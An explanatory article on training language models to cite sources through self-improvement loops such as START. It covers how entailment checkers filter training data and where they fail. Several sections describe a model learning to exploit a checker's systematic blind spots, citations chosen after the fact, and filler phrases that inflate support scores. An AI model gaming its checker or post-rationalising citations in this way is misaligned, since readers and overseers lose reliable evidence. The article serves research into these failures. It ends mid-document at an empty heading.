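# How checker errors can compound when language models train themselves to cite

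## What is a citation self-improvement loop?

A citation self-improvement loop is a method for training a language model to back its statements with references. The model answers a set of questions, citing sources. An automatic checker then tests whether the cited passages support the text, with no human grading. Developers retrain the model on the answers that pass, and the retrained model writes the next batch. The main example is START, which Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) presented in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*.

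### Why developers train models to cite

Language models can write false statements as fluently as true ones, and researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Citations help readers catch them. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) added that a model may also invent less if it sticks closely to its source passages. Early systems such as WebGPT and GopherCite already answered questions with references. In *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) set out two requirements for such systems. References should fully back every claim, and every reference should directly support the claim it accompanies.

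Models still often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write cited reports. For the commercial frontier models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the specific facts only 39 to 77% of the time.

Training a model to cite better requires examples of well-cited answers. People or a stronger model can write these, but Huang and colleagues consider both options too costly to scale. In self-training, the model writes its own examples instead, and the checker separates the good ones from the bad.

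### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a simple test. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". The reader may have to make a small inference. In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. It supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although it does not give his age.

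A claim passes the test if it follows from the cited passage, even if the passage is unreliable and the claim is false. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures.

Take an invented passage about a drug for high blood pressure (systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a reading):

> In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg in patients under 60. It had no effect in older patients.

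Four statements might cite it.

| Kind of statement | Text | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg in patients under 60. | Full |
| Same topic only | Doctors often prescribe the drug to older patients with high systolic pressure. | None |
| Dropped age limit | In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered patients' systolic pressure by 4 mmHg. | Partial |
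| Added strokes | In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg in patients under 60, who also had fewer strokes. | Partial |

The same-topic statement mentions the same drug, patients and blood pressure as the passage, but the passage contains nothing about prescribing. This is topical overlap. Onweller and colleagues measured a gap between on-topic pages and supported facts, which shows how often such overlap can be mistaken for evidence.

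The dropped age limit is harder to spot, because almost every word of the statement has a counterpart in the passage. The statement reads as a plain restatement, yet it would mislead a patient of 70. Paraphrase laundering is rewording that hides a lost qualification like this. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied a related problem, conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. They tested seven systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research, on four sets of research questions. At least 22% of the claims were materially overstated in every combination of system and question set. The systems' claims drew on many documents at once and a language model scored them, so the figure is not a rate for single sentences like the one in the table, but it suggests that lost qualifications are common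 in current systems.

The added claim about strokes has a different origin. Lower blood pressure generally goes with fewer strokes, so it is natural for a model with some medical knowledge to add the claim. It may even be true of this drug, but the trial passage doesn't support it.

All three faults differ from citing a source that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that problem in 3 to 13% of cited web addresses. Invented sources are a smaller worry in a training loop, where the model normally picks its citations from a short list of passages it has just received.

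### Support is not the same as use

A passage can support a statement that the model took from somewhere else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about Germany's capital. A model may have learned the answer in its original training, write "Berlin", and then look for a passage that matches. If it cites one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct, but the passage did not influence the answer. They call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if the cited passage was in the model's context, supports the statement, and causally influenced it.

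Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for the problem in a small model with 7 billion parameters. They copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that claim, left the original source in place, and asked again. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for about 3% on a fourth set drawn from other web pages. The experiment shows that a few matching words can cause a model to cite an irrelevant passage. It is weaker evidence about which passage the model relied on the first time, because adding the words also changes what the model reads.

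They then compared the model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents gave better answers but followed the planted words about as often as the original model did, so their citing was no more honest. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of roughly seven percentage points.

A citation loop can, at best, teach a model to cite passages that support its statements. The checker compares each statement with the cited passage, without any information about how the model arrived at the statement or chose the source. A model could therefore learn to cite passages that fully support its statements while drawing every statement from memory.

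### The checker

Many loops and benchmarks use an entailment model, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, as the checker. This classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Here the cited passage is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis. Entailment is a looser standard than logical proof, requiring only that a typical reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. It also depends on the order of the texts. The drug-trial passage entails the accurate statement, but the statement does not entail the passage, because the statement omits the result in older patients.

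A checker should judge a statement by the premise alone. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking text against its source, follows this rule, so a true statement still fails if the source does not support it. *TRUE* also reduces every verdict to yes or no, with partial support counted as failure, partly because filtering out bad text requires a yes-or-no decision. A perfect checker would accept the accurate statement about the drug and reject the other three. Real checkers make mistakes, including missing small inconsistencies in text that is otherwise correct.

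A general language model with written instructions can do the same job, but its ratings depend heavily on the wording of those instructions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes a citation precision prompt under which the judge rates a source as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. A judge that follows this rule correctly will pass both the dropped age limit and the added strokes. The prompt doesn't clearly cover the same-topic statement, since the only other rating is for a statement "almost unrelated" to the source.

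### One round of training

Suppose one training question is whether the drug lowers blood pressure, and the model receives the trial passage along with a few others. A language model chooses each word partly by chance, so developers can have it answer the same question many times and get different answers. Some will give the trial result accurately. Others will leave out the age limit or mention strokes.

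The checker then checks each answer statement by statement. Developers discard the answers that fail and keep the rest, a procedure called rejection sampling. Loops differ in how strict they are; START keeps an answer only if every statement passes. If several answers pass, developers can use another score to choose the best.

Selection helps even without training. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that their entailment model scored highest. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the share of sentences that the same model judged fully supported by their citations rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. Selecting for a score will raise it, but human raters also found the citations better, so the checker was detecting a real difference in citation quality. The answers were no more correct than before.

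Developers then fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the kept answers when given the same questions and passages. The model trains on whole answers, so if the checker misses a sentence that drops the age limit, the model learns from that sentence as well as from the four good ones in the same answer.

Fine-tuning of this kind wastes the rejected answers, so some loops add preference optimisation. It trains on pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and widens the gap in probability between them. The usual version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which needs no reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises the average of

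$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. The constant $\beta$ scales the comparison, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

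The checker's mistakes affect the model more directly when it trains on pairs of answers. If the checker passes an answer that omits the age limit and wrongly fails one that includes it, the pair trains the model to leave the limit out.

The retrained model then answers questions again, which starts the next round. In the simplest design, the checker stays the same while the model changes, so each new batch of answers comes from a model that earlier rounds have already moved towards whatever the checker accepts.

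### How researchers score citations

The standard scores come from Gao and colleagues and also use an entailment model. Citation recall is the share of statements whose cited passages, taken together, entail them. A statement without a citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation doesn't count if its statement lacks full support, or if the passage cannot support the statement alone and the other cited passages can support it without that passage. This rule can penalize a passage that supports half of a statement, a weakness that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

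Citation F1, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) reports alongside the other two, combines them in a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a model cannot earn a good F1 by doing well on one alone.

The accuracy of these scores depends on the checker's verdicts. Suppose an answer consists of the four drug statements, each citing the trial passage. Only one is fully supported, so recall, precision and F1 are all 25%. If the checker wrongly accepts the statement that drops the age limit and the one that adds strokes, all three scores rise to 75%.

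### Random and systematic errors

A checker can err by passing a statement that lacks full support (a false acceptance) or by failing one that has it (a false rejection). Both the number and the pattern of these errors matter for training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on features of the question or the output, such as a particular word or format.

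Suppose two checkers each receive equal numbers of the three faulty drug statements. The first accepts each statement with a probability of one third, whichever error it contains. The second accepts every statement that drops the age limit and rejects the others. Both have a false acceptance rate of one third, but only the second accepts one kind of error more often than the others, so a model that drops age limits will get those statements accepted every time.

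Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue in *Checking the Checkers* that a model can learn to trigger a checker's systematic errors, but not its random ones. They reviewed 58 studies of training with automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Most of that evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a wrong answer is easier to define than a badly supported sentence.

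In a citation loop, the same checker may catch most faults but consistently miss one kind. The first few rounds could then improve the model's citations overall while the missed kind keeps entering the training data. Does repeating the round produce more statements that only share a topic with their source, leave out an age limit, or add a fall in strokes that the source doesn't report?

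## How does START work, and what did each round change?

START is useful here because it repeats its training round three times, and Huang and colleagues published test scores after each one. It trains Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The checker, which stays the same throughout, is TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that shares its name with the 2022 comparison.

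When Llama-2-13B wrote cited answers without any preparation, only 3.24% of them passed the filter. START therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the model trains on cited answers that it has put together itself.

### The warm-up

Citing normally starts from a set of passages. The warm-up works backwards from an answer, in five steps:

1. The model answers a question from memory, in at most five sentences and without citations. Asked about the blood pressure drug, it might write that the drug lowers systolic pressure, that patients take it once a day and that it can cause dizziness.
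2. It splits the answer into separate claims.
3. The program sorts the claims into random groups, perhaps putting the first and third together.
4. For each group, the model writes a document of about 100 words that elaborates on the claims. Documents from other questions join the set as distractors.
5. The program returns to the original answer and cites, for each claim, the document that grew out of it.

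The citations should be right even though any of the facts may be wrong, because each document was written to state the claims that cite it. Huang and colleagues built 5,000 examples this way, and according to TRUE, the documents fully supported 92.3% of the statements. They used only a fifth of the examples for the warm-up, since a model that fit them too closely would give less varied answers later.

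The warm-up alone did not produce a model that cites well. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the warmed-up model's citation F1 was 23.5%, while a Llama-2-13B model with two worked examples in its prompt reached 38.9%. The warm-up helped in the first round, when 42.5% of the warmed-up model's answers passed the filter.

After the warm-up, all three rounds use the same questions and invented documents, and the model sees real retrieved passages only in the tests. The training material is probably easier than real sources, because a document written to elaborate on a claim will seldom restrict it. The trial passage, for example, limits the benefit to patients under 60, and the model may get little practice at keeping such limits.

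### How a round selects answers

For each question, the model writes several answers from the invented documents, and three scores decide which ones it learns from.

Attributability is the share of statements that the cited documents entail, according to TRUE. It must equal 1. Comprehensiveness is the share of the claims in the warm-up answer that the new answer covers, and it must reach 0.8. Robustness compares two probabilities that the model assigns to the answer $y$:

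$$\text{Robust} = \frac{P(y \mid q, D_{\text{rel}})}{P(y \mid q, D_{\text{all}})}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D_{\text{rel}}$ is the set of relevant documents, and $D_{\text{all}}$ also includes the distractors. A value near 1 means that the distractors hardly affect the answer. The reward combines all three scores:

$$\text{Reward} = \mathbb{1}[\text{Attr} = 1] \times \frac{\text{Compre}}{\text{Robust}}$$

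The first factor is 1 if every statement passes and 0 otherwise.

Huang and colleagues want a robustness near 1, but their formula divides by robustness, so it favours values below 1. An answer that covers 80% of the claims scores 0.64 if its robustness is 1.25, but 1.0 if its robustness is 0.8. A robustness of 0.8 means that the distractors make the answer more likely, which would happen if it used material from one of them. The harm is probably small, because the distractors come from other questions and TRUE should reject most statements that rely on them.

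A more serious gap is that the reward does not measure whether the answer is true. The comprehensiveness score compares the new answer with one that the same model wrote from memory, which may contain mistakes.

The model then trains on the highest-ranked answer to each question, and afterwards goes through preference optimisation (DPO) on two kinds of pair. In the first kind, the rejected answer passes TRUE but leaves out many of the claims. In the second, the rejected answer covers the claims but contains statements that fail TRUE. If TRUE fails a statement by mistake, a complete and accurate answer can become the rejected example in the second kind of pair, and the model learns to avoid it.

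### Scores after each round

Huang and colleagues tested the model on three sets of questions, with real passages. ASQA has 948 questions, and correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear word for word in the model's answer. ELI5 has 1,000 how and why questions from Reddit. Each comes with three reference claims, and correctness is the share that the model's answer entails. StrategyQA has 490 yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and correctness is the share for which the model gives the right yes or no.

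| Stage | Answers passing the filter | ASQA: F1 / correctness | ELI5: F1 / correctness | StrategyQA: F1 / correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | – | 23.5 / 39.2 | 10.0 / 11.9 | 9.5 / 61.2 |
| Round 1 | 42.5 | 72.0 / 42.2 | 48.9 / 11.3 | 46.4 / 73.4 |
| Round 2 | 90.2 | 78.5 / 42.9 | 65.3 / 10.0 | 53.0 / 72.7 |
| Round 3 | 95.9 | 80.0 / 44.2 | 65.6 / 9.6 | 58.2 / 69.6 |

All figures are percentages. Each round samples answers before training, so the pass rate in each row describes the model before that round's training, and the test scores describe it afterward. The pass rates are for answers about invented documents, while the test scores are for real passages. By the third round, the filter passed almost every answer, so it removed very few. On real passages, 24 to 40% of the finished model's statements still failed TRUE.

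Citation F1 rose in every round on every set, and most of the gain came in the first. Correctness rose steadily on ASQA but fell in every round on ELI5. On StrategyQA it jumped in the first round and then slipped by about 19 questions out of 490, which could be chance. The ELI5 fall is less likely to be chance, because it continued through all three rounds and left the model's answers covering about 70 fewer of the 3,000 reference claims. That is a fifth of the starting score, though Huang and colleagues call the fall slight. Unfamiliar questions probably didn't cause it, because the training questions also came from an ELI5 collection.

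The abstract reports an average gain of 25.13%, which is the mean of three relative improvements in citation F1, each over an earlier system. On StrategyQA, the earlier system scored 39.6%, but a model that Huang and colleagues trained on another model's answers scored 43.1%. Measured against that model, the gain falls from 47% to 35%.

Huang and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed. The next table gives the scores after the first and third rounds.

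| Version | Measure | ASQA | ELI5 | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full START | F1 | 72.0 → 80.0 | 48.9 → 65.6 | 46.4 → 58.2 |
| | Correctness | 42.2 → 44.2 | 11.3 → 9.6 | 73.4 → 69.6 |
| No warm-up | F1 | 34.4 → 62.4 | 14.4 → 42.2 | 17.6 → 41.9 |
| | Correctness | 35.7 → 28.6 | 12.1 → 6.4 | 65.9 → 70.4 |
| No preference training | F1 | 44.6 → 57.0 | 16.9 → 25.7 | 22.9 → 32.4 |
| | Correctness | 40.6 → 40.7 | 12.9 → 11.9 | 63.7 → 67.8 |

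Preference training produced more of the gain than filtering did. In the first round on ASQA, training on the selected answers alone raised F1 from 23.5% to 44.6%, and preference training then raised it to 72.0%. The difference was larger on ELI5. Without the preference pairs, F1 grew slowly and correctness changed little on ASQA and ELI5. TRUE's verdicts therefore appear to influence the model mostly through the rejected answers, whether those verdicts are right or wrong.

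Huang and colleagues found that more training on synthetic examples could not replace the filtered rounds. A model trained on these examples for up to ten passes never performed as well as one trained on them for two passes and then put through a single filtered round.

Citation quality and correctness diverged most in the version without a warm-up. Its citation F1 on ASQA nearly doubled while its correctness fell by a fifth, and on ELI5 its correctness almost halved. Only 3.24% of its first answers had passed the filter, so it began by learning from a small and probably unusual selection. Its pass rate then rose to 41.2% and 83.8%, so anyone tracking only the pass rate and citation scores would have missed the drop in correctness.

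### Why correctness can fall as citations improve

An answer can follow its passages exactly and still miss the reference claims if the passages don't contain them. If a model stops adding facts from memory, its correctness may drop while its citations really do improve.

The ELI5 scores fit this explanation. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, found that the five passages a model receives contain only 9.13% of the reference claims for ELI5. ChatGPT's answers covered 13.47%, so part of what it got right must have come from memory. START's correctness fell from 11.9% to 9.6%, close to what the passages alone could supply. The two papers used different ELI5 questions, so the match is only suggestive.

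On ASQA, the passages contained 57.65% of the expected answers. The version of START without a warm-up ended at 28.6%, about half of that, so a shortage of evidence is a weaker explanation for this result.

A model's citation scores could also rise while its answers get worse, if it drifts towards copying passages or making only a few safe statements. Gao and colleagues tested two such shortcuts on their benchmark. One used the top retrieved passage as the whole answer, with a citation to that passage, and the other used only the passage's first two sentences. Both earned almost perfect citation scores, but the full passage was far too long to read naturally, which lowered its fluency score, and the two sentences covered too little to score well on correctness. Huang and colleagues did not report fluency for START, so a drift towards long copied passages would be harder to notice.

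Copied sentences are still supported by their source, however, so a drop in correctness may mean that a model is satisfying the checker in ways that don't help readers, but it doesn't prove that the citations got worse. A yes-or-no correctness score also depends entirely on the first word of the answer, whatever the quality of the sentences and citations after it. One example answer in the START paper's appendix starts with "No" in response to whether the Curiosity rover outlived its expected lifespan, then explains that it has.

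Other training methods show a similar trade-off between citation quality and correctness. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained one version of their model for both and another for citation quality alone. On ELI5, the second had slightly better citation recall (62.9% against 61.3%) and slightly lower correctness (11.2% against 11.9%). In *A3*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a bigger change in Mistral-7B, another small open model. When they added preference training, its citation recall on ELI5 rose from 37.6% to 60.7% and its correctness fell from 8.6% to 6.0%. The rejected answers in their pairs had deliberately damaged citations or relied on irrelevant documents, so the trade-off can appear even when a checker does not choose the pairs.

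### The same checker trains and grades

A deeper problem with the citation scores in START's tables is that they come from TRUE, which START also uses in training to filter the sampled answers, measure how complete they are and help sort them into pairs. The tests also use TRUE to check whether ELI5 answers contain the reference claims.

If TRUE consistently accepts statements that leave out a source's age limit, it will count them as fully supported in both training and testing. Citation F1 will then rise as the model writes more of them, just as it would if the model had learned to cite more accurately, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the score.

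The scores still have some value, because TRUE judges many statements correctly. The tests also use real passages that the model did not train on, so the gains are more than memorised answers. The rise from 23.5% to 80.0% on ASQA is probably too large for a blind spot alone to explain. But it is unclear how much of the gain is real, and whether that share shrank from one round to the next.

Settling that requires a grader independent of training, like the reference panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In START's round-by-round results, only the exact match scores on ASQA and the accuracy scores on StrategyQA do not depend on TRUE. Both measure whether the answers are correct, not whether the citations support the text.

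Huang and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. One reason they give for their human evaluation is that the entailment model may not adequately detect partial support. They also list the loop's dependence on an outside entailment model as a limitation, since that model's performance affects the quality of the loop's output. They suggest that future systems might use signals from the language model itself. That would end the dependence on TRUE, but it would also remove a checker that does not change during training.

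In *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023) had already described both problems in their own system, AGREE. They warned that TRUE cannot effectively detect partial support and that its abilities limit both the evaluation and the training data.

### What human readers found

The best evidence that START's citations improved comes from human ratings. Two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree read answers from five systems and judged whether the cited documents gave each statement full, partial or no support. For comparison, the last column below shows citation recall as measured by TRUE, averaged over the three test sets.

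| System | Full support | Partial support | No support | Average recall by TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 76.2 | 18.3 | 5.5 | 66.2 |
| ChatGPT | 68.5 | 22.1 | 9.4 | – |
| Huang, Hu and colleagues | 58.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 52.0 |
| Model trained on answers from Llama-3-70B | 54.6 | 32.4 | 13.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-RAG, trained on GPT-4 data | 45.7 | 27.5 | 26.8 | 40.8 |

START had the most full support and the least partial support of the five systems. It did better than systems that were never trained on TRUE's outputs, which counts against the idea that three rounds with TRUE had filled its answers with half-supported statements. The annotators also rated it highest for comprehensiveness, at 4.6 out of 5, and just behind ChatGPT for correctness, at 3.5 against 3.6. Those ratings count against the idea that its answers were limited to a few safe statements.

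The last column supports the same conclusion. A model that had learned to exploit TRUE should score higher with TRUE than with human annotators, but START's human score is 10 points higher than its TRUE score. The other three systems with both figures also scored higher with people, by 5 to 15 points, so START does not stand out. The comparison is rough because the annotators read far fewer answers than TRUE graded. It also measures only the net difference. TRUE could be passing many statements that lack full support, and the human score would still be higher if TRUE were failing even more statements that have it.

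The annotators read only 150 answers, 30 from each system, with 10 from each test set. If each answer had about five statements, the margin of error on START's 76.2% would be roughly 7 points either way, and larger if the statements within an answer tend to succeed or fail together. START's 7.7-point lead over ChatGPT could therefore be due to chance. Its lead over the other trained systems is much less likely to be.

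About 77% of START's faulty statements had partial rather than no support, compared with 51 to 71% for the other systems. A checker that fails to detect when support is only partial would produce this pattern, because it would remove the worst citations and leave the subtler faults. But START's figure is based on perhaps 35 faulty statements, too few to distinguish it from most of the others. The annotators were also asked to name the type of each error, but the published results give only the three totals, so readers can't tell how many of the partly supported statements dropped a qualification and how many added a fact.

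Above all, the evaluation happened only once, so we can't tell whether full support rose in every round or peaked after the first and then declined while TRUE's scores kept rising.

### Other systems that train models to cite

Work in this field often relies on TRUE. The table adds one more system, APO. In *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) built it from automatically generated pairs of good and bad answers.

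| System | What checked the training data | What graded the test |
|---|---|---|
| START, Huang and colleagues | TRUE, over three rounds | TRUE |
| AGREE, Ye and colleagues | TRUE, which added the citations and picked the best of four answers | TRUE |
| FGR, Huang, Hu and colleagues | TRUE for rejection sampling, then a smaller entailment model for reinforcement learning | TRUE |
| APO, Li and colleagues | A critic model taken from Self-RAG | TRUE |
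| A3, Wang and colleagues | TRUE, as a single filter | The citation scores of Gao and colleagues, which use TRUE |

Only APO fully separates the two roles. But for its human error analysis, Li and colleagues reviewed 50 answers that TRUE had already marked as faulty, so they could find TRUE's false rejections but not its false acceptances.

In AGREE, TRUE selects the passage that each training sentence will cite, so its errors can go directly into the training data. In one published training example, the question is whether Robert Wadlow, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall, could have seen a bald spot on Frankenstein's monster from above. The answer describes the monster as having a square bald head and cites a passage about its appearance in one film from 2004. It takes the monster's height from an actor in a different film. TRUE accepted both citations. Each sentence has a basis in its source,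 but a strict reader might call the support partial because neither sentence says which film it applies to.

Huang, Hu and colleagues read 30 answers from their finished model and found that it had become more likely to copy from its passages. Most of its remaining citation errors (63%) were misreadings, in which the model distorted the passages' content or combined passages wrongly. Only 5% came from mixing up passage numbers. The sample came from three sets of questions, and misreadings of a single passage were common in the set whose answers are lists of names.

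A3 offers a partial test of whether sharing a checker inflates the score. Wang and colleagues filtered their training data once with TRUE and once with a different entailment model, ModernBERT, and trained a model on each selection. If TRUE strongly favoured models trained on data it had selected, the ModernBERT version should have scored clearly lower. With the best mix of distractor documents, citation recall on ASQA was 81.5% for the TRUE version and 81.0% for the ModernBERT version, and precision was 80.6% and 80.9%. The advantage of a shared checker was therefore negligible after a single filter. The experiment is weaker evidence about a loop, because stronger models wrote the training examples and the trained model's own answers were not fed back through the filter. The two checkers may also make some of the same mistakes.

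Wang and colleagues then asked three undergraduates to judge 100 examples from their dataset. The filter had kept only examples whose citation F1, computed with TRUE, was at least 0.9, which left 13,225 of the 31,823 in the main set. The students found the evidence sufficient in 78% of the sample. If the sample came from the filtered data, as seems likely, about one in five examples that passed this strict filter had insufficient evidence in the students' judgment.

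## What do automatic support checkers get wrong?

A checker's blind spots are the recognisable kinds of badly supported statement that it systematically accepts. They largely determine whether a training loop makes faults like those in A3's filtered data more common.

Researchers have looked for weaknesses both in entailment models from around 2022, such as TRUE, and in the general language models, usually called judges, that newer systems often use instead. A weakness in one kind of checker is not evidence of the same weakness in the other.

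### Topical overlap

An entailment model learns from a large collection of sentence pairs that people have labelled. In the standard collections, a premise usually entails a hypothesis that reuses its words, so a model can score well by counting shared words instead of comparing meanings.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measured this word-overlap bias. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on one collection and tested them on another, whose pairs they sorted by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model classified correctly.

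| Share of words in common | BERT: entailed / not entailed | RoBERTa: entailed / not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 / 13.3 | 99.7 / 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 / 83.0 | 95.9 / 92.7 |
| 40 to 60% | 74.2 / 91.9 | 85.8 / 90.2 |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5 / 96.7 | 68.6 / 96.0 |

Both models accepted almost any hypothesis whose words all appeared in the premise. Given a premise in which a young lady hugs an old man, such a model will usually accept that a young man hugs an old man. The bias mostly disappeared once the hypothesis contained even a few new words.

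In the drug-trial example, the same-topic statement, that doctors often prescribe the drug to older patients, shares only half its words with the passage. Both models correctly rejected about nine in ten bad pairs with that much overlap. Every word in the statement that drops the age limit appears in the passage, if we ignore an apostrophe, and the models accepted more than 80% of bad pairs in that range. Word-overlap bias is therefore a bigger danger with shortened restatements than with loose remarks on the same subject.

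How far this applies to TRUE is uncertain. Rajaee and colleagues did not test it, and BERT and RoBERTa, which they did test, are roughly a hundred times smaller. Their test sentences were also short descriptions of photographs. They found the bias hard to remove. On a separate set of full-overlap pairs, the most effective of three corrections raised BERT's accuracy on misleading pairs from 29% to 62% but lowered its accuracy on genuine entailments from 99% to 72%.

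In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested how much six automatic methods depend on surface cues, such as word overlap, when they compare a summary with its source. One was an entailment model, one generated questions and compared the answers, three were models trained specifically for this task, and the last was GPT-4o-mini with a written instruction.

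They first trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features alone. They called a summary easy if the classifier was right and confident, hard if it was wrong and confident, and medium otherwise. All six methods did best on the easy summaries and poorly on the hard ones, and performance dropped most sharply for the entailment model and the question-based method. The design guarantees some of this, because hard summaries are by definition those whose surface features led the classifier to the wrong verdict. But a method that ignored those features should have dropped much less.

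Ramprasad and Wallace then raised the scores without adding any evidence. They searched the best-scoring summaries for typical word pairs and chose the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document. Neither phrase contains a fact, yet the entailment model and the three specialised models scored these phrases alone more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries, on scales from 0 to 1. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. In an example chosen for effect, MiniCheck, one of the specialised models, gave 0.005 to the statement that water has a "structural memory" and 0.49 to the same statement with the fragment attached.

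Appending a random sentence from the source also raised the scores of most methods, by at least as much as a real correction did. The added sentence was accurate, but the original error remained. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed with any of this padding. START has some protection because TRUE must accept each statement separately, but a statement could still contain padding. TRUE was not among the six methods, so its response to filler is unknown.

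Recent model judges often miss citations to text that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and introduced errors of varying difficulty. The easiest errors substituted a different case. The hardest kept the case and changed only the page number, so the model received a page about the same dispute that did not support the point. Verma tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caught 93 to 100% of the substituted cases, but only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs.

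In one example, an opinion cites a ruling for the principle that statements must be read in context, but the altered citation leads to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and, in its explanation, attributed a sentence to the page that does not appear there. It invented similar justifications for about two-thirds of the wrong citations it missed, so asking a checker for its reasons is a weak safeguard.

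The detection rates may be slightly too low because some of the wrong pages probably did support the point. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 84 to 88% of a small sample. Verma also tried instructing the judges to check the specific page and any quoted words. This raised every configuration's detection rate, by 10 to 28 points on court opinions, but it also made every configuration reject more valid citations, by up to 25 points. The instruction did more to make the judges stricter than to help them tell good citations from bad ones.

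### Lost qualifications

The statement that drops the age limit is a case of paraphrase laundering. It adds no new details, so the checker has to detect the omission.

Checkers often overlook fine details. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven datasets of statements and sources that people had labelled, then examined 321 mistakes by GPT-3.5, which had explained each verdict. They traced 66% of the mistakes to fine details such as numbers, dates, particular events and logical connections. When GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted a statement for this reason, it had usually missed a detail of the statement (43%) or drawn an inference that the source did not justify (41%). For instance, it accepted a source describing a party leader who fell out of favour with the regime as support for the claim that he became a traitor.

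Another 27% of the mistakes may not all be due to the model. The human labellers had seen whole web pages, while GPT-3.5 received only extracts, so they sometimes judged different evidence.

GPT-4 had similar trouble in an earlier, smaller analysis. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on 242 answers from the search engine New Bing. They attributed 31% of its errors to fine detail, 22% to misunderstanding the task and 14% to comparisons of numbers or symbols. These percentages imply only about 36 errors. In one, GPT-4 accepted a salary of $131,930 although the source gave $132,147, on the grounds that the figures were very close. It did worst on statements that contradicted their source, and it labeled most of the ones it got wrong as supported.

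More recent judges differ mainly in how much exaggeration they allow. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, gave three judges 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video, along with the videos' transcripts. The share of claims the judges found unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, largely because it counted more claims as overstated.

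Human labels did not settle how strict a judge should be. One annotator, who read 102 claims, accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had rejected and rejected 14 that Grok 4.1 Fast had accepted. A second annotator read 101 other claims and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94% of them. A claim that omits an age limit given in its source is an overstatement, so whether it enters the training data could depend heavily on which judge the developers choose.

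### Partial support

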